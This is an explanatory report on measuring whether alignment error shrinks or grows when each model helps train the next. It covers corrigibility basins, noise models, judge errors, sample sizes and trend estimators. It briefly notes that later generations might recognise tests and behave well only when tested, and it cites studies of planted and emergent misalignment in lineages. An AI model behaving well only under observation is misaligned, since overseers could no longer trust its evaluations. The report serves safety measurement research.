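# Estimating whether alignment error shrinks or grows from a few noisy model generations

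## The question and a simple model of it

AI developers increasingly use one model to help train the next. The current model writes training examples, grades answers or chooses the better of two responses, and the developers train a new model on the result. Each pass is a *generation*, or round. The new model's behaviour may be closer to what the developers intended than the old model's, or further from it. *Alignment error* measures that distance with a number, such as the percentage of test questions on which a model gives a harmful answer, minus the percentage for an ordinary model of the same kind.

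Suppose a team measures the alignment error of its first model and again after each of five further rounds, and gets scores of 11, 7, 13, 11, 7 and 12. It has to decide whether to run a sixth round. If the error is shrinking, more rounds will reduce it without extra work. If it is stable, someone has to remove it by other means, but waiting does little harm. If it is growing, each extra round produces a worse model and the team should stop. The team therefore needs to estimate the *multiplier*, *a*, which is the factor by which the error changes in one generation. The error shrinks if *a* is below 1, is stable if *a* is 1, and grows if *a* is above 1.

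Experiments have produced more than one of these outcomes. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits in models, trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs, and found that the traits mostly persisted or decayed. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that safety got worse over successive rounds of training models on their own outputs, although the first model looked safe.

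### The basin-of-attraction claim

Before these experiments, Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that error might shrink on its own, because of what an AI would want its successors to be like. Christiano calls an AI corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. An ordinary agent prefers to build agents that share its own preferences. If it holds a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will probably persist, or drift further if the successors also copy badly. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. A range of slightly wrong starting points therefore leads to the same place, a "broad basin of attraction towards acceptable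 outcomes". Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where any slip would mean a fall.

In terms of the multiplier, this means *a* = 1 with some drift for ordinary agents and *a* below 1 for corrigible ones, as long as no single change is large enough to push the system out of the basin. Christiano concedes that some small changes would do that, and calls his argument "not at all formal". The reasoning still shapes plans for handing safety work over to AIs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* places a key hope in a "Basin of Good Deference", where each generation improves the alignment and wisdom of the next. The post expresses confidence that something like this basin exists, but grants that it is unclear how the basin works and how easy it is to end up in it.

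Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, objected that the overseer's values may be distorted too. People overweight the ideology of their day or take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, and an AI that moves closer to such an overseer's values also moves closer to their distortions. Calling the outcome safe therefore requires a second basin, around the overseer's true values, that pulls both human and AI towards them. Dai added that such a basin would equally help approaches that teach an AI human values directly, so corrigibility would lose its special advantage. One commenter suggested that the basin might be thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. Another asked whether it might contain several stable end points, some bad.

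Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that repeated testing and repair removes faults, but only those that tests can expose. He compares this to building a ship when you can test it only on a lake. The builder can quickly find and fix leaks and drag, but can't reproduce an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the ship's survival depends on how well the builder has worked out the difference in theory. The equivalent of the storm for an AI is the stage when it has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen expects iteration to "run out of fuel" before then, partly because training against examples of a bad behaviour may remove the behaviour and leave its cause. One commenter replied that an AI could flag problems as it begins to meet them. Gillen allowed that this might happen where the change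 is gradual, but thought most such changes were more abrupt.

Another commenter stated a measurable condition for a basin, which is that people and AI together must make forward progress on average, so that the process converges. That is a claim about the multiplier. An experiment can show whether each model is closer to the intended behaviour than the last, for one training recipe and the error sizes tried. A multiplier at or above 1 in nearly right models would count against a basin under those conditions. Such measurements cannot address Dai's objection, because the error is the distance from what the overseer intends, whether or not the overseer is right. They do not answer Gillen either, because a fault that no test triggers adds nothing to the score in any generation. The existing experiments also leave out much of Christiano's mechanism, in which an agent deliberately shapes its successors.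 The models in Roe and colleagues' chains only supplied text, and a fixed procedure did everything else.

### Chains of models

A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each one's outputs train the next. It begins with a *starting model*, generation zero, to which researchers usually give a known trait or fault on purpose, so that there is something to follow. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in sampling and training. The same recipe with a new seed gives a new lineage and can give a different result. (The "seed model" in Roe and colleagues is something else: their name for the starting model.)

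In a *restarted* chain, each generation trains a fresh copy of the same base model, so only the data carry anything forward. In a *continued* chain, each generation starts from the previous one's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so changes can also accumulate in the weights. When Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their predecessors' outputs, traits grew reliably in continued chains but mostly did not in restarted ones. A multiplier therefore applies to a whole training recipe, and a team that changes the recipe halfway should not expect the old value to hold.

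### The equations

Let *eₜ* be the true alignment error at generation *t* and *yₜ* the score that the team observes. The simplest useful model has two lines:

*eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + b + wₜ*

*yₜ = eₜ + vₜ*

The multiplier *a* is the fraction of the present error that passes to the next generation. The constant *b* is the error that every round adds, however good the previous model was. *Process noise*, *wₜ*, is random change in the model itself. *Measurement noise*, *vₜ*, is error from measuring the model's state with a limited set of test questions and a fallible judge. Both kinds of noise average zero.

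Process noise and measurement noise look the same in a single score but affect later rounds differently. If a bad test inflates the score in round 1, that mistake doesn't affect the score in round 2. If training happens to make the round-1 model 5 points worse, the damage carries over to later models. By round 5, about 2 of the 5 points remain if *a* = 0.8, but the damage has grown to more than 10 points if *a* = 1.2.

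Ecologists use nearly the same equations. In *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020) give the example of a fish stock, which changes through births and deaths while surveys count it imprecisely. They warn that some quantities in such a model may be impossible to estimate well, or at all, from the available data. Their version also allows the observations to be biased. This matters here because a judge that adds 3 points to every score would leave the multiplier unchanged but make a vanished fault look stuck at 3.

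A correction loop gives *a* and *b* a concrete meaning. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating control policies for robots, analyses such a loop with two rates: how effectively a round corrects errors, and how often a correction breaks something sound. Suppose, for illustration, that each round repairs 15 per cent of a model's faulty behaviours and spoils 5 per cent of its sound ones. The faulty share then follows the equation above with *a* = 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8 and *b* = 5 percentage points. Although the repair rate is three times the damage rate, a faulty share that starts above a quarter never falls below it, as the algebra below shows.

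### Fixed point, half-life and doubling time

A fixed point is a level of error that a further round leaves unchanged. Without noise, that means *e = a·e + b*, which gives

*e\* = b / (1 − a)*

For the correction loop this is 5 / 0.2 = 25 per cent. Subtracting *e\** from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance *eₜ − e\** is multiplied by *a* each round, so after *t* rounds it is *aᵗ* times its original size. When *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* is positive, the fixed point is a *floor* for any error that starts above it.

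The half-life is the number of rounds it takes for the error's distance from the floor to halve, ln 0.5 / ln *a*. It is 3.1 rounds for *a* = 0.8 and 6.6 for *a* = 0.9, so a five-round experiment would end before the distance had halved at *a* = 0.9. An error that starts at 10 with a floor of 5 is at 7.5 after one half-life. It is easy to misread the half-life as the time the error itself takes to halve.

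At *a* = 1 there is no floor. The error stays where it is if *b* is zero, and otherwise climbs by *b* every round in a straight line. Above 1 it grows exponentially, and when *b* is zero its doubling time is ln 2 / ln *a*: 7.3 rounds for *a* = 1.1 and 3.8 for *a* = 1.2. (A multiplier above 1 together with a negative *b* produces a threshold, below which error shrinks and above which it grows.)

Real training may not follow a straight line. The usual defence of assuming one is that almost any smooth process looks straight close to a fixed point. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), a theoretical study of models that retrain on generated data, accordingly analyses stability only near a fixed point and does not try to prove that one exists. A multiplier estimated from small errors may be a poor guide to how large errors change.

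### Reaching the target and drawing together

People use "converging" for three findings: the error falls towards zero, the error falls to a floor, or two lineages that started apart draw together. All three require a multiplier below 1. Falling to zero also requires *b* = 0, a strong condition because it means a perfect model would always train a perfect successor.

Two lineages that follow the same recipe need no further condition to draw together. Subtracting one error from the other cancels *b*, so the gap between them shrinks to *a* times its size each round, wherever they are heading. Mathematicians call a process a contraction if it brings any two starting points closer by at least a fixed proportion at every step. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) contrasts this property, in which paths converge on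 one another, with the older notion of stability about a given point. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) points out that contraction is attractive in practice because one can establish it without knowing where the equilibrium is. For the same reason, contraction is no evidence that the equilibrium is a good one.

As an illustration, if *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2, the floor is 10. A lineage that starts at an error of 30 falls to 16.6 in five rounds, while one that starts at 4 rises through 5.2, 6.2, 6.9 and 7.5 to 8.0. The gap between them shrinks from 26 points to 8.5, as contraction requires, even though the error of the second lineage doubles. So a rising error does not by itself imply a multiplier above 1.

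Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a similar result for language in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained restarted chains for ten generations from either natural or artificially regular text, with five seeds for each. They scored how systematically the form of a sentence followed its meaning; higher is better, and human text scores 0.43. The chains began at 0.41 and 0.52 and finished at 0.31 and 0.33, so they converged, but to scores worse than either start. The gap between them shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. Calculated from these published figures, the multiplier is about 0.84 per generation, which gives a half-life of about four generations. Rounding alone makes this estimate rough, since a final gap of 0.01 or 0.03 would give 0.79 or 0.88. Both scores also rose for the first three generations before they fell, which the equation above cannot reproduce with a constant positive multiplier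 and no noise.

### Five rounds, with and without noise

The table follows three invented lineages that start with a true error of 10 points, with *b* = 0. The first three columns of results have no noise. The other three add process noise with a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance alone produces about that much measurement noise on a test of 56 questions when the true rate is 10 per cent.

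| Round | *a* = 0.8, true error | *a* = 1.0, true error | *a* = 1.2, true error | *a* = 0.8, noisy score | *a* = 1.0, noisy score | *a* = 1.2, noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 20.7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

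Without noise, the lineages are easy to tell apart, since by round 5 the growing error is more than seven times the shrinking one. Noise makes their errors nearly identical, and the middle list is the one that the team described at the beginning had to act on. The shocks behind these columns were hand-picked to produce the resemblance, but none exceeds one and a half standard deviations.

A shrinking fault and a growing one can produce similar scores without extraordinary luck. With a multiplier of 0.8, the expected change from the first score to the last is a fall of 6.7 points, with a standard deviation of 7.4. With a multiplier of 1.2, it is a rise of 14.9 points, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A result of no change is 0.9 standard deviations from the expected fall and 1.3 from the expected rise, too close to rule out either multiplier. Eliminating measurement noise would raise both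 distances only to about 1.4. The remaining uncertainty comes from the training itself, so asking the same six models more questions will not remove it.

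## Measuring alignment error in each generation

Extra test questions reduce measurement noise, but the meaning of the error score also depends on how a team asks and marks them. A *readout* is the procedure used to score a model, and the same lineage can seem to improve on one readout and get worse on another.

### Rates, marks and probes

Researchers most commonly measure alignment error as the percentage of a model's answers that are misaligned. They give the model a fixed set of questions, and a second model (the judge) classifies the answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this method on two small open models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of examples. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task did not require.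 Kaplan counted hedged answers as misaligned, and counting them as harmless would lower the rate.

Benchmarks of harmful requests also give a rate, the share of requests that the model carries out. They make studies easy to compare, but a small benchmark gives an imprecise rate. With 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

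A judge can instead give each answer a mark from 0 to 100. The readout is then the average mark, or the share of answers below a cut-off. Marks record differences that a yes-or-no label misses, but an average can hide rare, serious failures. If 98 answers get 95 and two get 0, the average is still 93.1. A finer scale may also add little. When Kaplan tried marks from 1 to 7, 97 per cent of the replies from one comparison model got the top mark.

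To probe a model's internal activity for a trait, a researcher finds a direction in that activity that separates responses showing the trait from responses without it, then measures how far each model has moved along that direction. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers. The behaviour of the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers looked normal when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than a model trained on correct advice, and its reading on a power-seeking probe had moved 71 per cent of the way to that of a model trained only on harmful answers. A team that tests a lineage only with reasoning on could therefore miss a fault in the weights.

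Probes have the opposite weakness, because they react to harmless changes too. Training on *correct* advice had already moved the power-seeking probe about twice as far as the harmful content then added, without making the answers less aligned. (Behaviour and an internal probe also disagree in chains of models that pass on a liking for owls.)

### The Goal Drift Index

Some teams combine several signals into one index. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's current replies with its original ones:

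*GDI = 0.38·semantic + 0.12·lexical + 0.21·structural + 0.29·distributional*

- The semantic part turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes half of one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. Identical replies score 0.
- The lexical part compares how often each word or word fragment occurs, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
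- The structural part averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1.
- The distributional part is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new collections of embeddings, roughly the work it would take to rearrange one into the other.

Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from human labels of drift and set a threshold of 0.44, above which the process should stop. They had 18 tasks with three rounds each, which is little data for setting four weights and a threshold. In the main experiment, on 189 tasks, the index averaged 0.32 for writing code, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. The model received feedback in a new prompt each round but was not retrained, so these rounds were not generations in the sense used here. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5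 per cent.

The index measures distance from the starting model, not from the intended behaviour, so it cannot be used as a measure of alignment error. Researchers who plant a fault want the model to move away from its start. If the error shrinks towards zero with multiplier *a*, its distance from the starting value *e₀* after *t* generations is *e₀(1 − aᵗ)*. For a starting error of 10 and *a* = 0.8, the distances over the first five generations are 2.0, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and 6.7, so a drift index would rise and then level off while the fault was disappearing. The index in *SAHOO* also rose early and levelled off by rounds three to five, which is consistent with either recovery or damage. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures drift from misalignment.

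### The sampling error of a rate

Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer with probability *p*, and a team collects *n* independent answers. Each answer counts as 1 or 0 and has variance *p(1 − p)*, so the measured rate has variance *p(1 − p)/n*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score. (For marks from 0 to 100, the observed variance of the marks replaces *p(1 − p)*.)

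A multiplier is a ratio of errors, so what matters for estimating it is the size of the standard error relative to the rate:

*relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))*

Solving for *n* gives the number of answers needed for a chosen precision. For a relative error of 20 per cent, a team needs 225 answers when the true rate is 10 per cent, 475 when it is 5 per cent and 2,475 when it is 1 per cent. The 56-question test behind the noisy scores in the previous table has a relative error of 40 per cent at a true rate of 10 per cent. If the fault shrinks with a multiplier of 0.8, the team needs roughly a quarter more answers each round to keep the same relative precision. A test that is large enough for the starting model may therefore be too small to show whether a later model still has the fault.

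Comparing two low rates takes even more data. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent. Published rates of emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task) are often below 1 per cent.

### Many answers to a few prompts

Those sample sizes assume independent answers, but teams often reach a large *n* by asking a few prompts many times. If one prompt tends to provoke bad answers, all its answers share that tendency, and the hundredth adds little to the first ten. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation *ρ* between answers to the same prompt, the variance exceeds the simple formula by a factor called the design effect:

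*D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

With eight prompts, 100 answers to each, and a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 800 answers carry as much information as 73 independent ones. Adding prompts would help much more than collecting more answers to the same ones, because the effective number of answers cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by *ρ*, which is 80 here. Even 1,000 answers per prompt would raise the effective number only to 79.

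Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, equivalent to a design effect of about 9. Kaplan used six wordings of each question and measured design effects from 0.9 to 3.0. Kaplan also points out that one well-known evaluation of emergent misalignment has eight questions, so it has only eight independent units however many replies researchers collect.

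A bootstrap over prompts accounts for the clustering without an estimate of *ρ*. The analyst draws prompts at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one, keeps all the answers to each drawn prompt, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions (Kaplan used 10,000), the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. With only eight prompts the interval tends to be too narrow, but it still reflects the uncertainty far better than one that treats 800 answers as independent.

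The analyst should use the same draw of prompts for every generation in a lineage. A prompt that is difficult for one generation is usually difficult for the next, and much of this shared difficulty cancels when the analyst compares their scores. If two generations' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference. However, a fixed set of prompts has its own bias, which repeats in every generation, so the measured trend holds for those prompts but may not hold for others.

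Testing one model twice is a useful check on these measurements. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, a model's scores can differ between tests by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan's repeat tests typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the expected 5 per cent. Running the same model on different servers also moved scores by up to about 3 points, so it is better to test every generation in one session. The judge accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, and the models' own random sampling accounted for most of the rest. More questions would therefore have improved precision more than a better judge, although halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

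### Baselines and scales

Subtracting an ordinary model's rate as a baseline adds that model's measurement noise to the score. For example, a rate of 3 per cent from 1,000 answers has a relative error of 18 per cent. If the baseline is 2 per cent, also from 1,000 answers, the difference is 1 point with a standard error of 0.7 points, which is a relative error of 70 per cent.

A control lineage is a better baseline than the untouched model. It goes through the same number of rounds with the same amount of data but starts without the planted fault. A comparison with the untouched model could pick up error that comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the fault. For example, Kaplan found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice lowered its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

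Keeping the raw counts is safer than converting the errors to logarithms. If the error shrinks towards zero at a constant rate, its logarithm falls in a straight line with slope ln *a*. But noise on the log scale is about equal to the measurement's relative error, so it grows as the alignment error shrinks. After subtraction, some measured errors will also be zero or negative, and these have no logarithm. Dropping those rounds leaves the ones in which chance pushed the score up, so the error seems to stop falling. Raw counts also need care near zero, where the simple formula for the standard error is unreliable. If none of 100 answers is misaligned, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

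Rates near 100 per cent have a different problem, which affects lineages whose starting model shows a planted trait almost every time. Suppose each round halves the *odds* of a misaligned answer, *p/(1 − p)*, from a starting rate of 95 per cent. The rate goes 95, 90, 83, 70, 54, 37. Its round-to-round multiplier falls from 0.95 to 0.69, so the correction seems to speed up even though each round has the same effect on the odds. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, falls in a straight line. Near zero the logit and the logarithm of the rate almost coincide, so the choice between them matters mostly for common faults. Nobody can know in advance on which scale training acts evenly, so it makes sense to look at both.

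### Errors and changes in the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse how a judge's mistakes distort a rate. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of the misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. The measured rate is then

*f + (s − f)·p*

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02, a true rate of 10 per cent is measured as 10.8 per cent and a true rate of 1 per cent as 2.9 per cent, so a tenfold improvement looks less than fourfold. A team can estimate *s* and *f* from a sample that people have also marked, then recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *s − f*. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates of *s* and *f*.

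If *s* and *f* are constant, they don't change the multiplier, as long as the analysis allows for a floor. Kaplan argues on similar grounds that a judge need not be more capable than the model it grades, since its errors cancel in a comparison. *f* does cancel, but the difference is still multiplied by *s − f*. Kaplan's judge of medical advice caught 77 per cent of known harmful answers and passed all the correct ones, so *s* = 0.77 and *f* = 0, and a true fall of 10 points would be measured as 7.7.

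A judge that changes partway through is more dangerous, because it can make the error rate appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose the true rate stays at 5 per cent and *s* stays at 0.9, but a provider updates the judge between two rounds and *f* rises from 1 to 4 per cent. The measured rate then rises from 5.5 to 8.3 per cent, an apparent multiplier of 1.5.

Even an unchanged judge may mark one model's answers less accurately than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions. The value of *s − f* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, where the marks were hardly better than guesses. Applying the same correction to both models can reverse the sign of the difference between them, and Fiedler reports a real case of this. Successive generations of one lineage probably resemble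 each other more than those two models do, but a gradual change in writing style could still alter the judge's accuracy from round to round.

The team should store every reply and, at the end, mark all the generations again in random order with one version of the judge. People should check a sample from each generation, not only the first. If the test has to change, the team should run the old and new versions on at least two generations with different error levels, because the results from one generation can't distinguish a shift in scores from a change of scale.

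None of this helps if later generations get better at recognising tests and behave well only when tested. Kaplan's judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, though drift was no smaller on the most test-like questions than on the others.

### Incoherent and missing answers

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make its answers incoherent. Incoherent answers are neither aligned nor misaligned, and if a team counts them as harmless, the model will seem to be improving as it becomes less coherent. For example, if 10 per cent of coherent answers stay misaligned while the coherent share falls from 100 to 60 per cent, the misaligned share of all answers drops from 10 to 6 per cent. The team should report the coherent share of answers and the misaligned share of coherent answers separately.

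Kaplan dealt with a related problem. On 30 per cent of the questions, the reasoning model fine-tuned on correct advice ran out of space before answering at least once, which the original model almost never did. Kaplan reported these failures separately, but also found signs that the longest trains of thought carried more of the drift, so discarding them had probably hidden some of it. Scoring failures separately therefore prevents the worst confusion, but the remaining answers are still not a fair sample.

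### Two studies of successive public releases

Public models offer a shortcut, since developers release numbered versions that anyone can test. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions from each of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 items from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three prompt formats. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points, up or down, from one version to the next, and 47.5 per cent of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5 to 51.3, then fell to 24.7.

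Noise alone would produce some change between versions, so Fan and colleagues simulated scores without drift. They pooled the three versions of each model line to get one rate for each benchmark and prompt format, drew random scores from that rate, and measured the changes. These averaged 2.22 points, and the real changes were 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats the three formats as independent, although all three use the same 200 items and the same model. By this report's calculation, for a typical score of 55 per cent, complete dependence between the formats would raise the no-drift average to about 4 points, half the observed change. The treatment of answers that a program could not read mattered less. Counting them as wrong raised the average observed change to 8.93 points.

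*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two releases from each of four developers. It used 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, half of them with images, and collected 82,256 human ratings on a five-point scale. The table gives percentages of all ratings, calculated from the published counts.

| Older → newer release | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful | Stock refusals |
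|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2 → 26.6 | 15.2 → 12.7 | 62.8 → 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7 → 19.1 | 5.7 → 8.2 | 12.9 → 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62.4 → 54.9 | 53.4 → 43.4 | 2.1 → 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 38.6 → 33.9 | 30.9 → 26.9 | 31.1 → 40.0 |

Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT model. At the "mildly harmful" cut-off, its attack success rate was 1.38 times the older model's, but at the "moderately harmful" cut-off it was 0.83 times, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. Whether alignment error appears to grow or shrink therefore depends on the cut-off. The drop may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.8 points if each of the 726 prompts counts as one observation.

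The raters also changed. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and one of the paper's statistical models covers 29 participants, which suggests that the panels did not overlap. If the second panel was more inclined to call replies mildly harmful, that could explain part of the rise in "mildly harmful" ratings for GPT and Claude. It can't easily explain all the results, since the share of these ratings fell for Qwen. Having the second panel rate some of the old replies would have helped show how much the change of raters mattered.

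Even with better measurement, these series of releases would not be lineages. Developers change the training data, model size and method of instruction between versions, and neither study shows that one version's outputs trained the next. In the equation, *a* and *b* may both change at every step, and the new error may not depend on the old one at all. There is therefore no reason to expect the ratio of GPT-5's error to GPT-4o's to repeat with the next release.

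## Fitting a rate to one lineage

In a true lineage each model depends on the one before, so it makes sense to look for a constant multiplier per generation. Suppose a starting model has an alignment error of 24 percentage points and the next five generations have errors of 15, 17, 11, 12 and 10. The error has more than halved, but standard methods applied to these six values give multipliers from 0.25 to 0.86, or half-lives from half a generation to more than four generations.

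### Four estimators and six scores

The endpoint ratio is the quickest estimate. After five rounds the last score is 10/24 of the first, so the multiplier per round is (10/24)^(1/5) = 0.84.

The log slope uses all six scores. The analyst fits a straight line to their logarithms by least squares. The slope, −0.157, estimates ln *a*, which gives a multiplier of 0.86. Like the endpoint ratio, this method assumes that the floor is zero once the baseline is subtracted.

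To fit the equation *eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + b*, the analyst can regress each score on the previous one by least squares. The analyst plots 15 against 24, 17 against 15 and so on, then fits a line through the five points, with the slope estimating *a* and the intercept *b*. This method, called a first-order autoregression or AR(1), assumes that the scores contain no measurement noise. Here the slope is 0.25 and the intercept is 9.0, which implies a floor of 12, higher than the final score. If the analyst knows that the floor is zero and forces the line through the origin, the slope rises to 0.78.

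A state-space model treats the true error as hidden and allows for both kinds of noise. Here, the logarithm of the hidden error changes each round by ln *a* plus process noise, and each score adds measurement noise. For any trial values of the multiplier and the two noise sizes, the Kalman filter predicts each score from the earlier ones, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual scores to correct its estimate of the hidden error. The correction is larger when process noise is large relative to measurement noise. The analyst searches for the values that make the observed scores most probable. For these six scores, the best fit has zero process noise, so the result is the same as the log slope.

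The 95 per cent intervals in the table take each method's assumptions as true.

| Method | Floor | Noise | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint ratio | zero | process only | 0.84 | 0.59 to 1.19 |
| Log slope | zero | measurement only | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| AR(1) | estimated | process only | 0.25 | −0.67 to 1.18 |
| AR(1) through the origin | zero | process only | 0.78 | 0.49 to 1.07 |
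| State-space | zero | both, sizes estimated | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from how the methods treat the floor. Those that fix it at zero agree fairly well, while the one that estimates it gives a far lower multiplier. The noise assumption has little effect on the estimate but can change the conclusion, because the log slope's interval excludes 1 and the endpoint ratio's includes it.

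### The precision of the log slope

Let *s* now be the standard deviation of the measurement noise in the logarithm of a score, and *σ* the standard deviation of the process noise. On this scale, a value of 0.1 means a typical error of about 10 per cent.

Take measurement noise alone. With *T* rounds there are *T* + 1 scores, and the least-squares slope is

*slope = Σ(t − T/2)·ln yₜ / Σ(t − T/2)²*

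The sum in the denominator works out at *T(T + 1)(T + 2)/12*. Each logarithm has an independent variance of *s²*, so the standard error of the slope is

*s / √(T(T + 1)(T + 2)/12)*

With process noise alone, each round changes the logarithm by ln *a* plus an independent shock. The best estimate of ln *a* is the average of the *T* changes, and its standard error is

*σ / √T*

In that average, the logarithm of every middle score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave (ln *y_T* − ln *y₀*)/*T*, the logarithm of the endpoint ratio. If the tests are perfect, the last model already carries the effect of every shock, and the middle scores add only information about when the shocks happened. This information helps to estimate *σ* but not the multiplier.

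For five rounds the two standard errors are 0.24*s* and 0.45*σ*. Going from five rounds to ten divides the first by 2.5 but the second by only 1.4.

Conservation biologists have used the endpoint method before. In *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species*, Dennis, Munholland and Scott (1991) treat survival as partly a matter of chance. A species may prosper for a while despite a negative average growth rate, or become endangered despite a positive one. Similarly, a lineage with a multiplier of 1.05 can improve for several rounds by chance.

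When both noises are present, the variance of the log slope after five rounds is 0.057*s²* + 0.211*σ²*. Process noise contributes more than half of this variance when *s* is less than about 1.9 times *σ*. Below that point, a larger test makes little difference to the estimate.

The log slope is still a reasonable estimate under process noise, but the standard error that ordinary regression software reports for it is too small. For six scores with process noise alone, the software typically reports about 0.17*σ*, while the true standard error is 0.46*σ*. The endpoint method reports too large a standard error when all the noise is measurement noise, about 0.69*s* when the true value is 0.28*s*.

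Humbert, Mills and colleagues (2009), in *A better way to estimate population trends*, found the same pattern in simulated animal counts. They generated 5,000 series for each combination of trend, length and noise, and fitted a log slope, the 1991 method and a state-space model to each. All three gave nearly unbiased trends, even for series of five time steps, but their confidence intervals differed greatly. The log slope's intervals were much too narrow once process noise reached a tenth of the size of measurement noise, and the problem got worse in longer series. The 1991 method's intervals were too wide unless the process variance was more than five times the measurement variance. The state-space intervals were slightly too narrow, but their coverage was rarely more than 10 percentage points from the intended level.

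If the interval around a lineage's estimated rate is too narrow, an analyst can mistake a chance fall in alignment error for self-correction. Process noise in model training is unlikely to be negligible, so an analyst who reports a log slope should not rely on its printed standard error.

### Why AR(1) fits lean towards self-correction

An AR(1) fit with an unknown floor has a more serious problem, because it is biased toward correction. The fit estimates the long-run level from the same few scores. If one score is above their average, the others must on balance be below it, so a high score tends to precede lower ones, which looks like correction even when nothing pulls the error back.

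Maurice Kendall derived an approximate size for the bias in 1954:

*average of â − a ≈ −(1 + 3a)/T*

Here *â* is the fitted multiplier and *T* is the number of pairs of successive scores, which equals the number of rounds. At *a* = 0.9 and ten rounds, the formula gives a bias of −0.37. *Improved Coefficient and Variance Estimation in Stable First-Order Dynamic Regression Models* (Kiviet and Phillips, 2000) checked the formula against 250,000 simulated series for each setting and found a bias of −0.40 in this case. The table adds the paper's simulated biases to the true multipliers.

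| True multiplier | Average fit, 10 rounds | Average fit, 20 rounds | Average fit, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

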